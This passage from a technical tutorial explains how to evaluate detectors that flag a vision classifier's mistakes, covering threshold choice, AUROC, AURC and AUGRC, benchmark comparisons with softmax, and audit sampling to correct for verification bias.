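Some evaluators choose the threshold with the highest F1. This avoids having to decide on a budget or a recall, and it can be a reasonable way to compare detectors on one test set with a natural error rate. But F1 can reward a detector for flagging everything. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate, so

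$$F_1 = \frac{2e}{1+e}$$

A detector that flags every prediction has an F1 of 0.15 at an error rate of 8%, as calculated earlier, but 0.67 on a test set that is half errors. The invented detector's F1 also rises, from 0.62 to 0.80. An F1 of 0.67 is therefore respectable at an error rate of 8% but is no evidence of skill on a balanced set.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a detector gives every output the same score, flagging all of them maximises the expected F1, whatever the error rate. In the experiments in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuning the threshold for F1 also led the monitor to reject every test sample in 116 of 864 cases. The researchers attribute this to the uneven numbers of correct and wrong outputs in their tuning sets.

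Suppose the suspicion scores are calibrated probabilities, so that 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are wrong. Lipton and colleagues also show that the threshold that maximizes F1 is then exactly half of the maximum F1. If the invented detector can reach an F1 of at most 0.62, it should flag any output with at least a 31% chance of being wrong. A weaker detector with a maximum F1 of 0.30 should flag on less evidence, at 15%. These thresholds don't depend on the harm done by a missed error or a false alarm, so someone who knows those harms should use them to set the threshold instead.

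### Balanced accuracy

In terms of *r* and *f*, balanced accuracy, the average that Han and Zhang used for their detector, is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}$$

The formula for balanced accuracy does not include the error rate, and it gives the same score to flagging everything and flagging nothing. Choosing a threshold for balanced accuracy will therefore not push it towards either extreme just because one kind of output is rare. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* uses a similar measure, the geometric mean of *r* and 1 − *f*, which is zero at both extremes. Thresholds tuned on this measure gave higher precision but lower recall than thresholds tuned for F1 on artificially balanced data.

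Because of the same property, balanced accuracy doesn't show how much of a burden false alarms will be. The invented detector scores 82.6% whether its precision is 94%, 56% or 23%. A second invented detector, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 24.8%, has the same balanced accuracy. On the 10,000 images with 800 errors, it raises 3,000 flags, of which 720 are right and 2,280 are false alarms. It catches 160 more errors than the first detector but raises 1,840 more false alarms.

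Balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false alarm rate. For 10,000 outputs with an error rate of 8%, one point of recall is 8 errors and one point of the false alarm rate is 92 correct outputs. At an error rate of 2%, the figures are 2 and 98. A threshold that maximises balanced accuracy therefore flags every output whose chance of being wrong is above average. If the average is 2%, it flags even an output that is 97% likely to be correct.

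### A guaranteed error rate among accepted outputs

A user may care most about the error rate among the outputs that the detector accepts, which is 2.7% in the running example. Zhou and Wang's simulation showed how often the true error rate exceeds the target when a threshold is chosen to keep it within that target. To guard against this, the evaluator counts the accepted outputs and the errors among them in the calibration set at each candidate threshold. The evaluator then calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors, and chooses the threshold that accepts the most outputs among those whose upper bound is within the target.

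Gogulapati applied this with a target of 5% and a score based on entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The chosen threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and 15 of those were wrong, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 4.0%. On the test images, the same threshold accepted 84.8%, and 2.05% of those were wrong, compared with 7.1% of all test images. The detector flagged 75% of the classifier's errors (recall), and 35% of the images it flagged were errors (precision).

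This caution reduces the number of predictions that can be accepted. Gogulapati's bounds are wide because they had to hold at once for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size. With 250 calibration images instead of 1,000, the acceptance rate fell to 70.8%, and a weaker score based on distances between image features could not meet the target at any threshold. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 calibration examples, a 5% target and a 90% confidence level, a threshold would have to accept 149 of the examples without error, even using the tightest standard bound.

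Guarantees also differ in strength. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares three methods on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images. The least cautious method limits the error rate on average over many possible calibration sets. The most cautious limits it with high probability for the set the evaluator has drawn, and so accepts fewer outputs. The high-probability guarantee is more useful for a single deployment with one calibration set.

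### When a threshold drifts

The effect of a fixed threshold changes when the scores change, as they can when the model is replaced. At a threshold of 0.5, one of Sandireddy's fire detectors missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42. If an error detector takes its scores from the base model's confidence, updating the base model can have the same effect. The evaluator can still use the labelled calibration images after such an update, because their labels don't depend on the model. The evaluator only has to run the new model on them, work out which outputs are now wrong, and set the threshold again.

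A threshold can also fail on new kinds of image, even one that came with a guarantee. Cui and colleagues set thresholds on one collection of photographs to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 8%, then applied them to another collection. The error rate exceeded 8% in 68% and 78% of trials for two of the three models, but in only 2% for the third, so a good result with one model may not carry over to another.

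Zhou and Wang traced such failures to particular groups of images. They set a threshold for a detector of AI-generated pictures using a pooled calibration set from several generators. Among the images the detector accepted as real, the share of fakes was at most 2% for two of the generators and between 23% and 30% for two others. Pooling had averaged these rates together. Setting a threshold for each group and using the strictest one prevented most of these failures, but in one simulation it reduced the share of images accepted from 62% to 2%.

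In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, adding altered images to the calibration set helped when they included the kind of change that the monitor later encountered. Adding eight other kinds did not compensate when that kind was missing, and with the geometric-mean rule the monitor did better with ordinary images alone. Recalibration can also help with unfamiliar tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on monitors for robot-control models, reports that a fixed threshold of 0.5 had a balanced accuracy of 85.9% on familiar tasks and 79.2% on new ones. A conformal threshold scored 85.0% and 83.3%, though the results varied by about three points between training runs.

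The easiest warning sign to track during use is the share of outputs that the detector flags, which is *re* + *f*(1 − *e*), or 10% in the running example. If the error rate rises to 12% and the detector works as before, this share rises to 12.6%, which is noticeable within about a thousand outputs. The share would rise by the same amount if the error rate stayed at 8% and the false alarm rate rose to 7.6%. Reviewers can tell these cases apart by checking the flagged outputs, since precision rises in the first case and falls in the second. With a fixed review budget, the share of flagged outputs never changes, so reviewers can instead track the score of the last output that fits within the budget.

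Both checks miss some kinds of drift. Suppose new images raise the error rate to 12%, and the new errors are hard to detect, so recall falls to 48%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the detector now catches 576 errors and raises 421 false alarms. It flags 997 outputs with a precision of 58%, both almost the same as before, but the number of missed errors has risen from 240 to 624. Only an audit sample, drawn at random from the unflagged outputs, would reveal the change, because the share of errors among unflagged outputs has risen from 2.7% to 6.9%.

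## Comparing detectors across all thresholds

Precision and recall at one threshold are a poor basis for comparing two detectors, because the one with higher recall may simply have a lower threshold. The developer of a general-purpose detector also can't know which threshold its users will need. Researchers therefore combine the results for every possible threshold into one number that measures how well the suspicion scores rank wrong outputs above correct ones.

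An invented example, separate from the running one, shows how the usual measures work. A detector ranks ten outputs from most to least suspicious. The outputs at ranks 1, 3 and 6 are wrong, and the other seven are correct.

### AUROC and average precision

As the threshold falls, recall and the false alarm rate both rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half, so counting pairs is enough to calculate it. Three wrong and seven correct outputs make 21 pairs. The error at rank 1 is ahead of all seven correct outputs, the error at rank 3 is ahead of six, and the error at rank 6 is ahead of four, so AUROC is (7 + 6 + 4)/21, or 0.81. A random order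 gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

For a detector that gives only a yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 82.6% in the running example. AUROC stays the same if "correct" becomes the positive class, as long as the scores are reversed too. It does not depend on the vision model's error rate, so, like balanced accuracy, it doesn't measure what share of the flags will be false alarms.

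The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so it does reflect false alarms. Researchers usually estimate the area under it (AUPRC) by average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks where an error appears. In the example these values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so average precision is 0.72. On a large test set, a random order has an average precision equal to the error rate. A score of 0.5 is therefore good at an error rate of 8% but no better than a random order when half the predictions are errors. The score also depends on which class is treated as positive, and the ranking in the example scores 0.92 when that class is "correct". Jaeger and colleagues point out that average precision for errors is typically highest at the start of the base model's training, when the model still makes many mistakes.

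### AURC and AUGRC

A user who relies on the accepted outputs cares most about the errors among them. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted outputs (the risk) against the acceptance rate (the coverage). A lower area under this curve (AURC) is better. In the example, the system first accepts only the least suspicious output, at rank 10, then the two least suspicious, and so on up to all ten.

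| Outputs accepted | Errors among them | Errors as a share of accepted outputs | Errors as a share of all ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average over the ten acceptance rates | | 0.128 (AURC) | 0.100 (AUGRC) |

The last column contains the alternative that Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs, including the flagged ones, and call the result generalized risk. In the running example, the 240 missed errors are 2.7% of the 9,000 accepted outputs but 2.4% of all 10,000. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average share of all outputs that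 are wrong but accepted.

The two measures weight individual errors differently.

| Error at rank | Contribution to AURC | Share of AURC | Contribution to AUGRC | Share of AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 8% | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.0336 | 26% | 0.03 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.0846 | 66% | 0.06 | 60% |

The error at rank 6 has more weight in AURC because it is included even when the system accepts only five outputs. It makes up a fifth of the accepted outputs at that point, a sixth when the system accepts six, and so on. In AUGRC it always counts as one output in ten. The difference grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 outputs, an error ranked as the least suspicious output counts about 14 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking in AURC, and twice as much in AUGRC.

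Traub and colleagues show the effect on real images with two scores for CIFAR-10. One came from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier to put some of its confidence into an option to abstain. The other came from dropout, which runs the classifier many times with a random part of the network switched off each time, and was the entropy of the averaged prediction. The DeepGamblers classifier was more accurate and its score ordered the outputs better, but the dropout score had the better AURC. They trace this to a few very confident errors among the 446 that the DeepGamblers classifier made. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can magnify the labelling mistakes discussed earlier.

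The extra weight on confident errors comes from the shrinking denominator. Nobody chose it to match the harm these errors do, though someone particularly worried about them might welcome it.

### What each measure rewards

Three rankings with the same AUROC show the differences. Each has three errors among ten outputs.

| Ranks of the wrong outputs | AUROC | Average precision | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
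| 1, 3, 6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| 1, 2, 7 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.119 | 0.100 |

The ranking with errors at 1, 2 and 7 is the best of the three by average precision and the worst by AURC. Average precision rewards placing errors at the top of the list, and a team that can check only two outputs would find two errors with this ranking and one with either of the others. AURC rewards keeping errors out of the bottom of the list. A team that accepts only the bottom half of the list would let no errors through with the ranking 2, 3, 5 and one with either of the others. AUROC and AUGRC are the same for all three rankings because, when the number of errors is fixed, both depend only on the sum of the error ranks.

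Traub and colleagues give the exact relation between AUROC and AUGRC. With *e* as the error rate,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,e(1-e) + \frac{e^2}{2}$$

The first term is the amount added by errors that look less suspicious than correct outputs. The second term is what remains with a perfect detector. It is above zero because the average includes high acceptance rates, at which even a perfect detector must accept some errors. For the ten outputs, the formula gives 0.085 rather than 0.100 because it treats the curve as continuous, whereas 0.100 is the average of ten separate values. With 10,000 outputs, the gap is negligible.

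On CIFAR-10, the plain softmax score in Traub and colleagues' benchmark has an AUGRC of 0.0049, which means that about one output in 200 is wrong and accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates. This average includes rates that few users would choose, such as 10%. When some acceptance rates are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area under only part of the curve.

All four measures use only the order of the scores. To illustrate this, Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with the same predictions and the same ranking of confidence scores. One model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the other was always at least 90% confident. Both had an AUROC of 0.82. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a suspicion score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error, and the user still has to choose a threshold using labelled outputs.

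### When the base models differ

AUROC can improve because the base model gets worse. Suppose a new training method leaves all ten suspicion scores unchanged but makes the output at rank 2 wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong outputs | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Average precision | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| AURC | 0.128 | 0.149 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.120 |

AUROC and average precision both rise because the extra error is easy to detect, even though the system now makes four mistakes instead of three. AURC and AUGRC get worse, as they should. Jaeger and colleagues use a similar example to argue that each base model creates its own test set, because its mistakes are what the detector has to find. If one detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on one model's mistakes and another has 0.85 on a different model's, we can't tell from those scores which detector is better.

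Many detectors change the base model, for example by adding dropout or a second training objective. ConfidNet is a small network that uses the classifier's features to predict how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. Its developers reported a higher AUROC for it than for the softmax score averaged over dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. When they measured AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the detector ranks its errors, the dropout score did better on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better) and very slightly better on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053).

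Bernhardt and colleagues instead preferred AUROC because they wanted to measure only the quality of the confidence score. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, usually makes fewer mistakes than a single model, so it gets a better risk-coverage curve even if it is no better at detecting its mistakes.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If every detector checks the same fixed base model, *e* is constant in the formula above, so AUROC and AUGRC always rank the detectors in the same order and either can be used. If the base models differ, AUROC still describes how well each score finds its own model's errors, but AUGRC shows which system lets fewer errors through. For example, a base model with an error rate of 8% and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 have an AUGRC of 0.0106. A base model with an error rate of 4% and a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 have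 an AUGRC of 0.0085. The second system is safer on average despite its weaker detector. An evaluator should report the error rate, AUROC and AUGRC together so that readers can see where an improvement comes from.

Some researchers try to remove the effect of the base model's accuracy from AURC by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty estimates in segmentation, includes this "excess AURC" but warns that ignoring the base model's performance can spoil a comparison. Traub and colleagues cite evidence that excess AURC still depends on accuracy. The same subtraction works for AUGRC, where it leaves only the first term of the formula.

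Segmentation is another reason to use risk-coverage curves. A segmented image can be partly wrong, but AUROC requires a cut-off that turns each image into a success or a failure. AURC and AUGRC can use a graded error for each image instead. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) uses AURC as its main measure because AURC reflects both segmentation quality and how well the confidence scores rank the images.

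### The benchmarks that softmax survived

Plain softmax performed well in the 2022 comparisons by Jaeger and colleagues and by Bernhardt and colleagues, although the two groups used different measures.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research communities that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. They used two kinds of classifier and six image collections, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue samples. They tested on ordinary images, images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, new varieties of known classes, and objects from unknown classes. On all of these except unknown classes, either plain softmax or softmax averaged over 50 dropout runs was best or close to best. The table gives AURC for the convolutional classifier on two of the ordinary test sets.

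| Score | CIFAR-100 | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| ConfidNet | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| DeepGamblers abstention score | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Learned confidence score by DeVries and Taylor | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Bernhardt and colleagues tested their nine scores on one dataset each of colon tissue images, kidney cell images, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. They trained each model five times, kept the architecture and the use of dropout the same where they could, and measured AUROC and the share of errors missed at a false alarm rate of 20%. The result in favour of softmax held when they repeated most of the comparison with two other architectures. Softmax did better than chance on every dataset, with an AUROC above 0.75, but at a false alarm rate of 20% it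 still missed a large share of the errors on most of them.

Some of these comparisons rest on few errors. The ultrasound test set had about 156 images, and the classifier, at 74% accuracy, got about 40 of them wrong. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05 by a standard approximation, so small differences between detectors could be due to chance. With the 800 errors in the running example, the standard error would be about 0.01.

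Traub and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, then reran it with 13 scoring methods to test whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC mattered. The earlier study had recommended AURC. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set and ranked the methods on each one. Switching to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets, and the rankings under each measure were stable enough across the resamples that chance was an unlikely explanation. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the switch moved the DeepGamblers abstention score from eighth place to third.

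The finding that no method beat plain softmax in every test still held under AUGRC, but softmax often ranked in the middle of the table. It came between third and twelfth on the six ordinary test sets. Averaging softmax over dropout runs improved it in most settings. A classifier trained with DeepGamblers, with its softmax averaged over dropout runs, beat plain softmax on all six ordinary test sets. On tissue images from a new source, however, it did worse, with an AUGRC of 0.149 against 0.091 for plain softmax. A developer who expects only familiar images can therefore find a better detector than plain softmax, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect the advantage to last when the images change.

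### Two scores and two thresholds

In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, methods for spotting unfamiliar images did best only on images very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. Their advantage largely disappeared when the unknown classes resembled the known ones, and softmax did better on corrupted images and new varieties of known classes. A system could therefore use such a method alongside softmax. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for such a system, which accepts an output only if one score indicates that the image is familiar and another that the prediction is probably correct. The test set mixes ordinary images with images from unknown classes, and accepting any answer for an image from an unknown class counts as an error.

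The two measures are DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds, with accepted correct outputs as the positive class. DS-AURC is the average, over all acceptance rates, of the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves. The acceptance rate counts only ordinary images. Like AURC, DS-AURC divides by the number of accepted outputs, so it also gives extra weight to confident errors.

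A pair of scores can't do worse than either score alone on these measures, because one threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect. Only the size of the gain is therefore evidence for double scoring. On CIFAR-100 with very different images mixed in, such as handwritten digits and textures, softmax alone had an AURC of 0.368. Gram, a score for unfamiliar images, was far worse alone, at 0.549, but together they reached a DS-AURC of 0.313. When the unfamiliar images looked more like the ordinary ones, the best pair had a DS-AURC of 0.196, only slightly better than softmax's AURC of 0.203.

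The best thresholds are also chosen on the test set itself, which a user can't do in practice. To check this, Li and colleagues chose thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. They used ReAct as the score for unfamiliar images.

| F1 on the test images | Thresholds from the validation images | Best thresholds for the test images |
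|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct alone | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores still helps, by about one percentage point over ReAct alone. But the DS-F1 of 31.9% is almost six points higher than the result with thresholds chosen in advance. ReAct alone with ideal thresholds beats the pair with thresholds chosen in advance, so in this test a well-placed threshold helped more than a second score. This is only one experiment with one pair of scores, but it gives good reason to treat DS-F1 as an upper limit on performance.

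In the same paper, none of the 18 alternatives, used alone, had a higher F1 or a lower AURC than plain softmax on ImageNet with similar-looking unfamiliar images mixed in, but several did on CIFAR-100 with very different images mixed in.

### Baselines for a learned detector

A learned detector should have to beat the plain softmax score of the same base model on the same images. For a model that answers in text, the closest equivalent is the probability the model gave its answer. If the detector needs several runs of the base model or a large second network, the comparison should also include softmax averaged over dropout runs, which can use a similar amount of computation. If the detector changes the base model, the evaluator should use AUGRC to compare the changed model and its detector with the original model and its softmax score.

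Rounding can make softmax look much worse than it is. A confident classifier often gives its top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so those outputs can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. At the usual 32-bit precision, rounding affected 82% of the images and AUROC was 85.9%. At 64-bit precision, AUROC was 94.9%. A new detector with an AUROC of 90% would therefore appear better than softmax at 32-bit precision but worse at 64-bit. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the classifier's raw scores to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax.

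Tied scores can also distort AURC. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published program put outputs with equal scores in an arbitrary order, which adds noise to the result. The evaluator should accept or flag tied outputs together.

Random and perfect rankings provide the ends of the scale. For the running example, with an error rate of 8%, they are:

| | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|
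| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.08 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.08 | 0.0033 |
| AUGRC | 0.04 | 0.0032 |

An AURC of 0.05 here would be closer to a random detector's score than to a perfect detector's, though it may look impressively low to someone who expects a scale from 0 to 1.

Several recent papers do include a confidence baseline. Li and colleagues use softmax both alone and in their pairs. Han and Zhang, Gogulapati, and Cui and colleagues also report a confidence baseline. Four papers are too few to show that the practice is universal, so before accepting a claim that a new detector is better, readers should still check whether the paper reports this baseline and what numerical precision was used to compute it.

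## Estimating missed errors when only some outputs are checked

The measures described so far need the correct answer for every image, including those the detector doesn't flag. A labelled test set supplies these answers, but once a detector is in use, reviewers usually check only the outputs it flags. In the running example, they check the 1,000 flagged outputs and find that 560 are wrong, so detection precision is 56%. They don't see the 240 missed errors, and they can't calculate recall without that number.

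### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Most patients who test positive go on to a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy, but few of those who test negative do. Calculating the test's accuracy only from patients who had the second examination therefore gives a distorted result. Statisticians call this verification bias, a term from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also proposed a correction.

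Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and biopsies of 75 of them find disease in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, and biopsies of 40 of them find disease in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400, so their 5 cases represent 50. Similarly, the 50 cases among the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans represent about 67 among all 100. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

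Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

An error detector's results can be distorted in the same way. Suppose reviewers also check 500 unflagged outputs and find 13 errors. If they pool all 1,500 checked outputs, the detector flagged 560 of the 573 errors and 440 of the 927 correct outputs. Its recall appears to be 98% but is actually 70%, and its false alarm rate appears to be 47% but is actually 4.8%.

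### Drawing an audit sample

The remedy is to choose the unflagged outputs at random and scale up the result.

1. Review all 1,000 flagged outputs, of which 560 are wrong.
2. Draw an audit sample of 500 from the 9,000 unflagged outputs and check it. Suppose 13 are wrong, or 2.6%.
3. Apply this share to all 9,000 unflagged outputs, for an estimate of 234 missed errors.
4. Divide the errors caught by the estimated total. Recall is 560/(560 + 234), or 71%.

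The outputs to check must be chosen at random. The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats unverified cases as missing data. The corrections commonly assume that the choice of cases to verify depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. Random selection guarantees this, but relying on user complaints does not, because people complain about the mistakes they notice.

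Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, worked out the statistics of this design for algorithms that search medical records. They also simulated slightly non-random sampling, in which reviewers were more likely to check a missed case than a correctly cleared one. This lowered the recall estimates, and the confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

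Thirteen errors is a small number, and another random draw could easily have produced 9 or 18. The Wilson interval allows for this. For an observed share *p* among *n* audited outputs, its two ends are

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.026 and *n* = 500, the interval runs from 1.5% to 4.4% of the unflagged outputs. That is 137 to 396 missed errors, and hence a recall between 59% and 80%. The 560 caught errors add no uncertainty for this batch, because reviewers checked every flag. Tang and colleagues use a different interval, which also takes into account that the audit covered one eighteenth of the unflagged outputs. Here it gives the same result after rounding.

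An interval of 21 points is too wide for many decisions. If the team audited 2,000 outputs and again found 2.6% wrong, the interval would narrow to 65% to 76%.

Tang and colleagues measured how much such estimates vary, using 2,503 patient records for which they already knew every answer. The algorithm's true recall for cancer recurrence within three years was 63%. They repeatedly reviewed all the positives and a random sample of 125 negatives, and 95% of the resulting recall estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

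The average estimate in that test was 65.5%, slightly too high. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains that because recall is a ratio, an audit that by chance finds too few errors raises the estimate by more than an audit that finds too many lowers it. In his document search example, which sampled 100 of 100,000 unretrieved documents, the true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%. In the running example, with 500 audited outputs, the bias is less than half a percentage point.

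The method also relies on the reviewers being right. If they wrongly marked 1% of the correct unflagged outputs as errors, the estimate would rise by about 88 missed errors, and a true recall of 70% would appear to be 63%.

A team can repeat the audit on each new batch to watch for the hidden drift described earlier. If 6.9% of the unflagged outputs were wrong, as in that example, an audit of 500 of them would find about 35 errors instead of 13. The interval for 35 errors is 5.1% to 9.6%, which does not overlap the earlier interval.

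Many published results have no confidence interval. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined the 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference, and found confidence intervals in only one.

### When the audit finds no errors

A small audit may find no missed errors, which makes the estimated recall 100%. In the running example, this would happen in about 26% of audits of 50 outputs, even though the detector misses 240 errors. Webber points out that developers who evaluate their own work by the estimate alone have an incentive to keep the sample small.

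Cronin and Vickers found an example in a published study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer. The study examined 122 of its 435 participants by the reference method and found no missed cases among them, so it reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have reduced the corrected recall to 70%.

When random checks of unflagged outputs find no errors, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the share of errors among those outputs. If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An evaluator who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below 3/*n*. After 500 checks without an error, the limit is 0.6%, or 54 missed errors among the 9,000 unflagged outputs, and recall is at least 91%. After 100 checks without an error, the limit is 3%, or 270 missed errors, and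 recall could be as low as 67%.

Tang and colleagues give an exact version for a batch of known size. They allow a 2.5% chance that the limit is wrong, instead of 5%, to match the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval. With 500 checks, their method gives an upper limit of 64 missed errors and a lower limit of 90% on recall.

### How many outputs to check

Before building a labelled test set, an evaluator can work out how many errors it needs. To estimate a recall of *r* to within a margin *d*, the number is

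$$n_{\text{errors}} = \frac{z^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

For a recall of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 323 errors. Finding that many means labeling about 4,000 random images if the error rate is 8%, and about 16,000 if it is 2%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of errors and images needed. The 323 errors are only enough to estimate overall recall to this margin, because the count for any single type of error will be much smaller.

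A team that already reviews every flag only has to do the audit. For the 10,000 outputs in the running example, Tang and colleagues' formula gives a margin of 5 points with about 1,900 audited outputs. If the error rate were 2%, with the same recall and false alarm rate, the audit would need about 5,000 of the 9,391 unflagged outputs. There would then be only 200 errors in total, so missing a few more or a few less would change recall considerably.

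### Checking more where errors are likelier

Most outputs checked in a random audit are almost certainly correct. If the detector gives suspicion scores, the team can check more of the outputs just below the threshold. Suppose the 2,000 most suspicious of the 9,000 unflagged outputs contain 180 of the missed errors, and the other 7,000 contain 60. The team audits 250 from each group, so each output's chance of selection is 1 in 8 in the first group and 1 in 28 in the second.

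Suppose the audit finds 23 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. Scaling up 25 errors in 500 would give 450 missed errors and a recall of 55%, which is far too low because the sample contains too many suspicious outputs. The team should instead count each error from the first group as 8 and each from the second as 28, which gives 23 × 8 + 2 × 28 = 240 missed errors.

In general, if output *i* has a probability *πᵢ* of selection, the estimate is

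$$\text{missed errors} = \sum_{\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Each missed error has a probability *πᵢ* of entering the sample and adds 1/*πᵢ* to the estimate when it does, so on average it adds one. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the suspicion scores are poor, as long as every unflagged output has some chance of being selected.

With Tang and colleagues' method, the interval for recall is now 60% to 78%, about 18 points wide instead of 21. A simple random audit would need about 720 outputs to get an interval this narrow. The best split gives each group a share of the audit proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of the group's outputs that are errors. Here, that means 235 outputs from the suspicious group and 265 from the other, so an even split is close to ideal. However, the interval is itself rather uncertain because the second group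 had only 2 errors.

Gains in practice may be smaller. Tang and colleagues used a random pilot sample to decide whether to concentrate the remaining checks on high-risk patients. This reduced the estimate's typical error by about 4% in simulations where the risk scores were most informative. It did not help consistently on real patient records, probably because the algorithm had already flagged the patients with the highest scores, so the remaining scores were less informative about who had been missed.

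The same weighting has saved much more work in counting objects. *DISCount* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2023) used it to count roosting birds in radar images and damaged buildings in satellite images. A vision model roughly counts the objects in each image, and people check images chosen with probability proportional to that count. The final estimate is the model's total multiplied by the average ratio of the true count to the model's count in the checked images. Random sampling needed 9 to 12 times as many checks for the same accuracy, even though the best models for finding roosts had an average precision of only about 50%.

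*Active Testing* (2021) uses weighted sampling to evaluate models. It selects images one at a time, and a second model, called the surrogate, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each remaining image. The worse the prediction, the more likely the image is to be selected. The surrogate can learn from each new label, so the probabilities may change after every draw, and the weights must account for this. If the surrogate is confident but wrong about an image, that image has a very large weight and can distort the estimate. A common safeguard is to give every image a small minimum chance of selection.

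### Using a second model's labels

A team can also ask another model to check all the unflagged outputs and use people to correct for its mistakes. This is prediction-powered inference. Let *p* be the share of errors that people found in the audit, *g*ₐ the share of audited outputs that the second model called wrong, and *g* the share it called wrong among all the unflagged outputs. The estimated share of missed errors is

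$$p + \lambda\,(g - g_a)$$

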